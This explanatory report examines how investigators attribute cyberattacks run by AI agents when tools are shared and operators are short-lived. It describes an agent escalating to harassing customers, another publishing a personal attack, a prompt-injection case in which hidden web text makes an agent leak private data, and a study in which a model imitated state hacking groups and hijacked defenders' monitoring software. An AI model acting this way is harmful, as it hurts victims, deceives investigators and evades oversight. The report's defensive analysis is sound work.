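# Attributing Incidents Carried Out by AI Agents When Operators Are Short-Lived and Tools Are Shared

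## What attribution is, and what AI agents change

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is responsible for an incident. In computer security, the incident may be a break-in, a theft of data, an online fraud or a flood of requests that knocks a website offline. Investigators work back from the traces the incident left towards a person, a company or a government. Prosecutors, insurers and foreign ministries need the result because they cannot act against an unknown party.

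AI agents complicate this work. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act on computer systems as well as write text. The person or organisation that sets it running is its operator. Most operators call the model over the internet from a provider, the company that hosts it and keeps records of the calls. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of published reports, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or plausibly did, 177 of them in 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 attacks, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The tracker includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Even the 25 autonomous attacks had an operator of some kind, and because an agent cannot be fined or jailed, attribution in practice means identifying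 that operator, and sometimes whoever pays the operator.

### Several answers to "who did it"

Clark and Landau argued in *Untangling Attribution* (2010) that "the attribution problem" is several problems. A person who asks who attacked may want to know who owns a machine, where it is, or which individual was behind the attack. In a botnet denial-of-service attack, for example, someone hijacks thousands of computers and uses them to overload a website. To stop the flood, the defender needs the IP addresses of the attacking machines immediately, even if the list is incomplete. To prosecute whoever controls the botnet, the police need to identify a person, but they can take months to do it.

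There is often an organisation or a state behind the individual who carries out an attack, and Rid and Buchanan (2014) built their account in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* around moving from one to the other. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the attack was carried out, including how the intruder got in and what the code did. At the operational level, they ask what the attack looks like as a whole and what sort of attacker it implies, considering technical traces alongside political context and developing competing hypotheses. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, since a log file can settle how an intruder entered but very rarely why.

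The remedy is to gather more kinds of evidence. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions, discovered in 1998, into the US Defense Department, NASA and other organizations. Investigators began with forensic data from the breached machines, but they could tie the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings.

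Investigators can know much more at one level of attribution than at another. In November 2026, for example, Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, inferred the flaw, drafted an attack and launched it. Google could explain in detail how the attack was carried out, but its evidence of who was behind it was Russian-language comments in the code, and it named no group or state. Rid and Buchanan list language among the clues that a careful attacker can fake fairly easily.

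Analysts also need a way to record what they know and what they lack, and the usual one comes from *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013). The model describes each event in an intrusion as an adversary using a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (servers, domain names, email accounts) against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond, and each has its own confidence value. The adversary corner is generally empty when analysts first discover an event. They fill it by following the links between corners, for example from a malicious file on the victim's machine to the server it contacts, and from that server to other victims.

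The basic diamond model has no direct link between victim and adversary. An analyst who starts with the victim has to go through the capability or the infrastructure, but many attackers share the same software and rented servers. An extended version adds a direct link for motive, which helps when the choice of victim is unusual, but much less when an agent attacks any system with an unpatched flaw.

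Caltagirone and colleagues also split the adversary corner into the adversary operator, who conducts the intrusion, and the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it. They may be the same person.

### From act to sponsor

For incidents that involve agents, these distinctions stretch into a longer chain. Each link takes its own evidence and yields its own conclusion.

| Link | Evidence that goes in | Conclusion that comes out |
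|---|---|---|
| Act | The victim's logs, files and messages | What happened, when, and to whom |
| Techniques | Tools, commands, order of steps | Which earlier intrusions this one resembles |
| Infrastructure | Network addresses, domain names, server rental records | Which machines carried the attack, and who rented them |
| Model | Features of the agent's output and behaviour | Whether an agent acted, and on which model |
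| Provider account | The provider's records of model calls | Which customer account made the calls |
| Person | Payment and identity records, reused usernames, slips | Who controlled the account or the machines |
| Sponsor | Intelligence sources, money, orders, political context | Whether a state or other body directed the work |

Analysts often call an attacker's characteristic ways of working TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures). When several intrusions share techniques or infrastructure, analysts group them into an activity cluster before they name any actor, and many investigations stop at the cluster.

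Investigators can sometimes skip a link in the chain or follow it out of order. In 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike traced the username "cpyy", which had turned up in a series of breaches, through registration data to a named man. One of his photo albums had a folder called "office", and the pictures in it matched a building in Shanghai that housed Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing because several independent sources agree, though they note that some leading security firms are sceptical of research into online personas.

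One missing link can prevent the rest of the chain from being traced. If the operator runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it without a provider, there is no provider account to find. Where an account does exist, the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful act but not the model calls behind it, while the provider has the calls, filed under an account, but cannot see what the agent did in the world. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the connection to an OpenAI agent was found only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

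Establishing one link in an attribution does not establish the next. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment as independent findings. The law of state responsibility depends on keeping them separate.

### What a clue is worth

Suppose an intruder uses a technique that group A is known for. How much should that move an analyst towards blaming A? The answer depends on two numbers, and people tend to look at only one of them. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clue is if the suspect did it with how probable it is if someone else did:

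likelihood ratio = P(clue, if A did it) ÷ P(clue, if someone else did it)

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that A is responsible, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). The technique appears in 60 per cent of A's intrusions and in 10 per cent of everyone else's, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 intrusions, A commits 20 and leaves the technique in 12 of them, while others commit 80 and leave it in 8. The technique therefore appears in 20 intrusions, and 12 of those, or 60 per cent, are A's.

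Suppose a popular agent framework (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) now has that technique built in, so that it appears in 50 per cent of other people's intrusions. The ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability rises only to 23 per cent. The clue is weaker, even though Group A works as it did before, because many other intruders now leave it too.

An analyst may multiply the likelihood ratios of clues that are independent. Three independent clues with a ratio of 6 each would raise the 20 per cent probability to 98 per cent. But if all three come from one toolkit, anyone who has the toolkit leaves all three, and together they are worth no more than one clue, which raises the probability only to 60 per cent. Wrongly multiplying ten weak clues with a ratio of 1.2 each would give 61 per cent, even if all ten came from the same common download. A long list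 of matching techniques may therefore amount to a single piece of evidence, and this problem gets worse with agents.

Rid and Buchanan distrust this sort of arithmetic. They warn that abstraction can hide a lack of insight, and they suspect even the Diamond Model's formalism of exaggerated precision. They have a point about the numbers. Nobody has a census of intrusions, so any "10 per cent" comes from the cases that analysts happened to find and attribute, some of them perhaps wrongly. But their own examples use the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio, without the figures. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a later program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. Rid and Buchanan also say that code found in intrusions everywhere is of little use for identifying anyone.

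Agents can lower the ratio in two ways. An impostor can use one to leave A's habits behind, and different operators can leave the same habits because they run the same model. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. In its experiments, one model played five state hacking groups on a practice network. In the ten runs where the model took over the network, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques it used appeared in the documented profile of the group it was imitating. In eight of those ten runs, it also turned the defenders' own monitoring software into a channel for controlling the attack, a technique that appears in none of the profiles.

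### A shared tool and an ephemeral operator

ARTEX is an example of a shared tool. It is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find security holes. Its developer published it in August 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, it works with any language model, turns a goal written in ordinary words into commands, and needs little human attention after that. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes that others committed with it and took the code down in October. By then, copies, modified versions and a paid edition were in circulation, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet.

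The list of ARTEX users is the important part for attribution. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it ties to China, "Sleet" for groups it ties to North Korea, and "Storm" with a number for clusters it has not yet fully identified. Storm-3358 is after money, and it began attacking financial firms with ARTEX in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Spies from two countries, a criminal group and a security consultant working under contract may therefore all leave the same traces. Microsoft could still tell the six groups apart, so it had evidence other than the tool.

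That is not surprising for the established groups. Microsoft describes them as using ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, so analysts can still compare new activity with their older habits. Ephemeral operators are harder to attribute. These are people or small groups that assemble an attack from rented, free or stolen parts, run it for days or weeks, and abandon all of it. Tracking by technique relies on repetition, and Rid and Buchanan call the persistent group, which keeps its tactics, infrastructure and kind of target from one operation to the next, a key heuristic of attribution. When an operator runs only one operation, analysts have no others to compare it with.

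Even the name on the AI provider's account may mislead, because it can be that of an earlier victim. Greig reports an Amazon finding that groups used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen keys to pay for further theft.

### Old difficulties and new ones

Much of this predates language models. Attackers have long broken into one computer to attack a second from it, and Clark and Landau considered such multi-stage attacks the hardest to deter, especially when they cross borders. Criminals were renting out botnets well before 2010. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that off-the-shelf attack kits such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit had already blurred the differences between groups. States also hide behind hired hackers, which *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats as a particular obstacle to holding the sponsor responsible. Chocron and colleagues, who propose a new tracing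 method, concede that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people and that existing methods can solve an individual case. They worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can close them, because every case takes its own investigation across several organisations.

Some of the changes go deeper, because they can weaken clues that investigators used to rely on. Skill used to narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan could rule out nearly everyone for Stuxnet because so few had the knowledge, money and test equipment. But according to the FBI's alert on ARTEX, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Scale used to suggest an organisation, but Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used twelve agents against targets in eleven countries.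 And when the agent chooses the commands, the habits visible in the log may reflect the model and the framework more than the human.

Agents also leave evidence that human intruders do not. Every call to a hosted model passes through a company that can log it under an account. The automated tools are also noisy. Otto reports that Google's analysts found they trade stealth for speed. Whether investigators are better or worse off overall depends heavily on whether the agent used a hosted model and, if it did, whether they can get the provider's logs in time.

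### Three kinds of incident

Investigators can't assume that an incident carried out by an AI agent was deliberate, as they can with a burglary by a person. Whether it was deliberate affects both the search for whoever is responsible and what happens after the search.

A malicious operator intends the harm and will usually try to hide, while a careless one causes it by setting up a legitimate task badly. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Its operator has no reason to hide and may not know that anything is wrong, so notifying the right account might resolve the incident. But the victim still has trouble finding that account.

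Agents can also do things nobody intended. In another of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works, and it escalates to harassment. In a different case, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and begins sending out private data. Here the account leads to an innocent operator, but the party to find is whoever planted the text.

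Deciding whether an incident was careless or accidental is a judgement about fault, and it requires different evidence from identifying whose agent caused it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability law, considers an agent that allegedly responded to criticism with a personal attack on the critic, published without human review. Configuration files, prompts, scheduled tasks and platform logs would show what the operator had authorised. Liability would then depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the possibility that agents trigger one another's actions, spreading responsibility across owners, users and designers. A correct attribution may then name several parties.

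### How sure is sure enough

Attribution comes in degrees, so a finding should state both the probability that a particular actor was responsible and the confidence in that estimate. Confidence means how good the evidence behind the probability is, and US intelligence agencies grade it as high, moderate or low. An estimate of 60 per cent deserves much less confidence if it rests on one matching technique than if it rests on intercepted messages, payment records and a seized laptop. New evidence could easily overturn the first estimate but would probably change the second only slightly. Rid and Buchanan urge governments and companies to use the intelligence analysts' vocabulary of estimation, and they argue that being open about a finding's limits makes it more credible.

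The certainty attribution requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking traffic requires very little, and the defender does not have to know who group A is. Clark and Landau observe that if a defender cuts off an innocent machine for a few minutes, its user fails to reach one website, which happens for all sorts of reasons anyway.

Naming a state is different because a wrong accusation damages the accuser's credibility and may provoke retaliation. But no judge sets the standard of evidence for a public accusation, so governments decide for themselves when attribution is good enough to act on. According to Rid and Buchanan, the political stakes also affect how much effort governments put into attribution.

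Courts do set a threshold, which in common-law countries requires a civil claimant to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The 60 per cent in the worked example would meet it if a judge trusted the figure, but the 23 per cent would not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and 60 per cent is far too low for that. The prosecutor must also prove the case against a particular person, including, for most computer crimes, what that person knew or intended, whereas technique matching can identify a group at best.

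## Recognising an attacker by techniques

Investigators can link a break-in to a known group by matching its techniques. They start with the traces the intruder left, such as records of which programs ran, malicious files, network addresses and the email that began the attack. Analysts then describe these traces in a common vocabulary. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, has published since 2015.

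In ATT&CK, a tactic is what the intruder is trying to achieve at a given point, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Phishing is a technique for getting in, and one of its sub-techniques is the "spearphishing attachment", a malicious file emailed to a chosen person. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks. It also profiles 182 groups.

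Translating a description of an attack into ATT&CK techniques takes judgement. For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), people labelled sentences from attack reports published by security firms. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two competent analysts can therefore start with different lists of techniques for the same intrusion.

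Next, analysts ask whether the intrusion belongs with others. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has published its rules for this, and Wilhoit and Falcone presented them to other analysts in *From clusters to actors* in September 2025. In Unit 42's example, a bank receives a phishing email with a malicious attachment, a second bank finds the same file on its machines, and a blog post ties the file to a suspected phishing campaign. This is enough for Unit 42 to create an activity cluster, which it gives a number and a label for the apparent motive.

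Unit 42 is much slower to conclude that a cluster is the work of one actor. It normally watches for at least six months, and it looks beyond ATT&CK techniques to the exact tools, commands and settings. It also grades each piece of evidence for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. It initially rates an IP address "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and change hands quickly. Before naming the actor, the team wants several pieces of evidence at every corner of the diamond model, and a review board discusses the case; if the evidence falls short, the cluster keeps its number.

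This can take years. Unit 42 described malware called Bookworm in 2015 and completed the link to a group it calls Stately Taurus in 2025. An operator who disappears after three weeks will rarely get past the first stage, although Unit 42 allows faster promotion when a major incident yields an unusual amount of evidence.

Even named groups are categories that analysts create. MITRE defines its groups as clusters of activity tracked under a common name, and notes that different organisations' versions of a group may overlap only partly.

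### What gave groups away

All of this relies on attackers repeating themselves. An intruder can change an IP address in minutes, but a team that changes its way of working has to learn new tools and routines. Private malware was especially useful, because a program that only one team has points to that team wherever it turns up. Working hours helped too, because over months the times when intruders log in and compile files can reveal a working day in a particular time zone. Analysts also looked at the language of comments and phishing emails, and Unit 42 tracks mistakes, such as typos in commands or a developer's nickname left in a file.

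Agents make several of these clues less reliable. An agent can work all night, write a fluent email in most languages and type its commands without the operator's usual slips. The operator still chooses when to start it and whom to attack, so some of the operator's habits may still be visible.

Shared tools had weakened the method well before that. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) counted 26 groups that use Cobalt Strike, a commercial package for penetration testers, and 46 that use Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Groups working for the same government also share tools. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports that shared tools and overlapping targets make North Korean groups harder to tell apart.

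Saha and colleagues counted how many groups do something that no other group does. Of the 152 groups then in ATT&CK, only 52 (34 per cent) used a technique that no other group used, while 111 (73 per cent) used unique software. They then added Malpedia, a larger database, along with the vulnerabilities and further techniques mentioned in thousands of reports. Of the resulting 807 groups, 64 per cent had no distinctive behaviour.

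That last figure reflects thin records more than groups behaving alike. The combined data held no recorded behaviour for 389 of the 807 groups. Of the 418 groups with some record, 291 (70 per cent) had at least one unique behaviour. Some of these behaviours must only appear unique, however. APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, is the only one with network denial of service in its profile, but flooding a network with traffic is a widely known technique.

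MITRE's 2020 guide, quoted in *The Adversary's Taxonomy* (2025), advises against attributing an intrusion from ATT&CK techniques alone, because several groups use the same ones.

### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

In February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went offline, so people could not print their tickets, and the wifi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony.

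Later that month Talos, Cisco's threat research team, showed that the clues pointed in several directions. The routine that destroyed files wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large ones, as did malware from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of North Korea's Lazarus Group. Another part shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password stealer used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz. A function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of APT10, also Chinese. The program spread through networks much as NotPetya had in 2017. Talos pointed out that the Bluenoroff routine was publicly documented, so anybody could have copied it. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* warned more generally that analysts who accept weak enough similarities in code can tell a coherent story about North Korea, China or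 Russia.

The strongest clue seemed to be the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into most programs they build, listing the tools and components used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one from Bluenoroff. Security Affairs quotes the security firm Kaspersky as finding a "100% match" with Lazarus malware and no overlap with any other known file, clean or malicious. A clue that only one suspect has ever left would normally have a very large likelihood ratio.

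The header was a forgery, copied from a Bluenoroff file. Kaspersky's analysts, writing on its research site Securelist, explain that they discovered this by comparing the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, which dates from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Microsoft library that did not exist then, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The analysts then found another version of the wiper with a genuine header, which the attackers had apparently compiled less than two hours after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

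The discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it. Talos had already said that malware alone could not establish who was responsible, and that intelligence agencies might hold evidence they would not share. The British government publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

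Kaspersky detected the forgery because the label did not match the contents. Imitation by an agent is harder to detect this way, because the agent actually carries out the other group's techniques. The logs are then accurate, and there may be no fake label to find. Analysts have to look for things the real group would have done and the intruder did not.

### Five state groups played by one model

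*Synthetic APTs*, a June 2026 study by Balassone and colleagues, tests this kind of imitation. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled, long-running attacker, usually a state.) The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in an agent framework called CSI. For each of five groups, the researchers wrote a prompt of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) based on that group's ATT&CK page, including its typical techniques and example commands. The rest of the instructions were the same for every group.

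The attacks took place on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that simulate real organisations. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a hospital and a government agency with about 15 machines in total. A second AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker started. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. Each of the five personas attacked both ranges against both defenders, which made 20 runs of about six hours each.

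The researchers counted the company network as compromised in all ten runs and the military range in none of its ten. The results differed because the company network was fairly open and had default passwords on important systems, while barriers between parts of the military range kept attackers at its edge. The table shows the results from the company network.

| Persona | State | Techniques used that are in the group's profile | Machines taken from Opus 4.6 | Machines taken from alias2-mini |
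|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 33 of 41 (80%) | 3 | 6 |
| APT28 | Russia | 32 of 45 (71%) | 6 | 12 |
| APT41 | China | 27 of 42 (64%) | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Russia | 25 of 42 (60%) | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 21 of 38 (55%) | 8 | 10 |

The difference between the ranges is not entirely clear-cut, because the APT44 persona took two machines in one run on each. The study counts the run on the company network as a win for the attacker, though the defender had contained the attacker at two firewalls. It counts the run on the military range as a successful defence because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

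The percentages in the table measure precision, the share of the agent's techniques that appear in the profile of the group it was imitating. High precision doesn't require a close resemblance, since an intruder who scans a network, guesses a password and copies some files might score close to 100 per cent against dozens of groups. The study also measured the share of each group's relevant techniques that the agent used, which was between 4 and 34 per cent across all the runs. The abstract concludes that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, but the discussion concedes that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles".

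The likeness is even weaker in the behaviours meant to distinguish the personas. Balassone and colleagues name one each for three personas: logging in with stolen password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) for APT28, tricking the network's central server into handing over its password data for APT29, and intercepting passwords as users log in for APT41. Other personas also used all three. The Lazarus agent used stolen hashes, the APT44 agent extracted the password data from the server, and the APT28 agent intercepted logins.

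An analyst would have had other reasons for doubt. None of the agents wrote custom malware, got in by phishing, encrypted its control traffic or cleaned up its traces. The APT29 prompt described a group that stays hidden for months or years, but one defender noticed that agent after about two hours and the other after 35 minutes.

### Does technique-based attribution collapse?

The study did not test whether its imitations would fool a human analyst, because no analyst received the logs and tried to name the attacker. It therefore cannot show "the collapse of TTP-based attribution" announced in its subtitle. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because the prompts included public pages from the same catalogue that was used to mark the results. Real analysts can compare an attack with private records, including the commands and settings that Unit 42 asks for. The labels came from the same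 language model, which turned each run's logs into a report for a human supervisor to check.

The sample is also small, covering one attacking model, one framework and five of more than 140 groups. The study lists these limits and reports a preliminary test in a separately developed framework, which reproduced the results only for APT28 and APT29. All four lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops CSI and supplies alias2-mini to governments. The company stands to gain if agents look formidable, though the paper declares no competing interests.

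Two separate findings remain, and the word "collapse" conflates them. The first concerns imitation. An agent's techniques depend partly on its prompt, and whoever wrote the prompt may have no connection with the group it describes. The evidence for this is modest because many of the matching techniques were common. Agents make imitation easier, but it was possible before them. A skilled human team could read the same ATT&CK pages, and Olympic Destroyer's makers went to more trouble than that.

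The results are stronger for the other finding, that agents playing different groups converge on similar techniques. All 20 runs began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agent also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' monitoring software. If an established group adopts an agent, the group's new intrusions may no longer resemble its old ones.

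The experiment does not show how much of the convergence comes from the model. All ten attackers on the company network faced the same machines, and Velociraptor was protected only by a preset password. Human intruders might have made the same choice, but the experiment included no human team for comparison. Balassone and colleagues say that most of the techniques outside the profiles were adaptations to the network.

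Analysts can counter imitation with evidence that is not in the group's public profile, such as private malware, exact commands, or the sort of victim the group usually picks. Convergence requires evidence from outside the agent, such as a reused server, a payment or an unusual target, because no amount of detail about the agent's commands will distinguish two operators who gave it the same job. Convergence therefore hinders attribution most when operators are short-lived, because they have no earlier operations to search for such links.

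On the military range, four of the ten runs left evidence of only three or four techniques, all or nearly all of them generic. A defender who stops an agent early may have almost nothing to base an attribution on.

### Language models as the analysts

Investigators can also use agents. Security firms have far more logs and reports than their staff can read, and researchers have tested language models on most steps of the procedure.

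Language models can identify attack techniques in simple test cases. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) ran 347 scripted attacks on Linux computers and gave the system's records to seven open-weight models. The models did worst on raw logs, which often exceeded the amount of text they could take in at once, and better when software had first condensed the logs into a map of what the attacker's programs did. Each scripted attack had only one correct label, though, and a real intrusion has many. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their labelled sentences from threat reports, where one sentence can describe several techniques. The best model scored 0.22 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed techniques and false ones and has a maximum of 1.

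Naming the group is a different task, and scores vary widely between models. In *CyLens* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4o named the right actor 40 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a much smaller model trained for threat intelligence. In a case where the right answer was the Mirai botnet, OpenAI's o1 described the culprit only as an "outside attacker".

Both OpenAI models date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. A higher score could still mislead, because these tests tend to use published cases with public answers, which a model may remember. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 reports on attacks by groups that MITRE had listed up to 2020, and expected the models to know the material already.

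Even with that advantage, the models in the study by Mezzi and colleagues reached a precision of only 0.76 on full reports, which averaged 3,009 words. Earlier studies had reported 0.83 to 0.89 on single sentences and short paragraphs. Real reports often mention other groups that have used the same methods, and the models confused these with the group the report was about. They also gave different answers when asked the same question twice, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. An automated system could therefore attribute an intrusion to the wrong group and mark the attribution as nearly certain.

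Better models may fix much of this, but they would still be vulnerable to imitation if analysts gave them the wrong task. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) breaks attribution into separate tasks. In its example of linking an intrusion to an actor, the task is to pick the actor whose past techniques match those observed. If the attacker is an agent working from a group's ATT&CK page, that means comparing the intrusion with the page its operator copied. The study lists spotting false flags as a separate task, but its example is planted text that mimics another group's tools, and an agent can imitate the group's behaviour without planting any text.

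## Rented tools, disposable infrastructure and the traces operators leave

If an agent's commands do not identify its operator, investigators have to look at what the operator needed to start the attack: a framework, a model, a server to run them on and a network address to work from. Most operators download, rent or steal these things rather than build them. This removes some of the evidence that attackers used to leave, but a hosting company, an earlier victim or another third party may have kept a record.

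### Frameworks and their copies

Anyone can download a free framework without registering, so investigators have no customer list to search. Withdrawing the framework does little to change that. ARTEX's developer published it on 26 July 2026 (some reports say August) and took it down on 8 October, saying the project would become closed source. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the takedown had no effect on copies already downloaded. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies, some under new names. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the takedown. Some of these consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers.

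The modified copies of ARTEX are of some use to investigators. If thousands of people run the original and twenty run a particular variant, finding that variant on a victim's systems narrows the list of suspects far more than finding the original.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, lists traces that defenders can use to recognise ARTEX activity. For example, ARTEX tries hundreds of possible web addresses on a target's site and looks up the victim's location through a particular public service. Anyone who runs ARTEX may leave these traces, and the FBI describes the people behind the attacks only as "a variety of malicious cyber actors".

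The FBI reports that the ARTEX installations under attackers' control mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. An investigator outside China would therefore often have to ask a Chinese company for account records, and the company would have none if the operator ran a downloaded model.

The Wall Street Journal has identified ARTEX's developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. That does not help identify the users, since Microsoft has seen both Chinese and North Korean groups use ARTEX. The language on a recovered console may also reflect only which copy the operator chose, because one copy is an English translation.

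YAC News describes a ready-made ARTEX package with a backdoor that gives outsiders control of the computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November. Nobody has publicly reported any use of the backdoor, but an outsider could use it to launch an attack from an ARTEX operator's server, and investigators who traced the attack there could wrongly blame the operator.

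### Stolen and resold model access

Running agents against hundreds of targets consumes a lot of tokens. In a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The security firm CrowdStrike studied four attackers, two of whom got into numerous organisations using only simple frameworks. It concluded that the token budget limits such campaigns more than engineering does, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026).

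Operators who pay for tokens leave a payment record and a customer account. They can avoid leaving either by stealing access. In October, attackers broke into user accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money. Forlini reports that some people lost as much as $1,700. Investigators of such a theft can still look for the address the thief logged in from and the time when spending jumped.

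Other operators buy access from a reseller. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Microsoft has sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over such resale. The provider may see a single account with many people's requests mixed together, and only the reseller knows who paid for which. Each operator is therefore harder to find, but investigators who catch a reseller may get its customer list.

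An operator can also avoid model providers by breaking into an organisation's cloud account and running an open-weight model there. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a threat cluster it links to China, of doing this. No model provider can log the calls. The cloud company can record when the machines started and which login started them, but that login belongs to the victim.

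### Proxy networks and short-lived servers

An IP address usually gave investigators a place to start, though it never proved identity. Residential proxy networks make it a weaker lead because they send a customer's traffic through ordinary people's home connections, so the target sees only a household's IP address.

In June 2026 the firm Include Security and an independent researcher, Buchodi, described one source of these connections, a software component inside free apps. The Hacker News reports that users accept it on an opt-in screen and that its advertised pool exceeds 150 million addresses. The findings concerned the bulk copying of web pages, not break-ins, but the target's logs would be misleading in either case. The household probably knows nothing about the traffic, so identifying the buyer depends on whether the proxy company keeps records and will hand them over.

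Servers are just as easy to replace. An operator can rent a virtual server by the hour, then delete it along with any logs on it. In the campaign in the headline of the September Hacker News article, a criminal group's agents harvested thousands of credentials in less than six hours, far less time than a police request to a foreign hosting company usually takes.

The hosting company may still have a record of the order, with an email address, a payment method and a time. The name on it may be false, but people tend to reuse an email address or username, as "cpyy" did, or choose the same company and settings every time. These habits can help analysts connect servers that no longer exist. If an operator only ever rents one server, analysts have nothing to connect it to.

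### Ransomware affiliates

Criminals changed names long before they used AI agents. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Many gangs rent their ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and share the ransom with the gang. The brand on the ransom note therefore identifies the software, but the intruder may be any of the gang's affiliates. When a brand closes, its affiliates join another.

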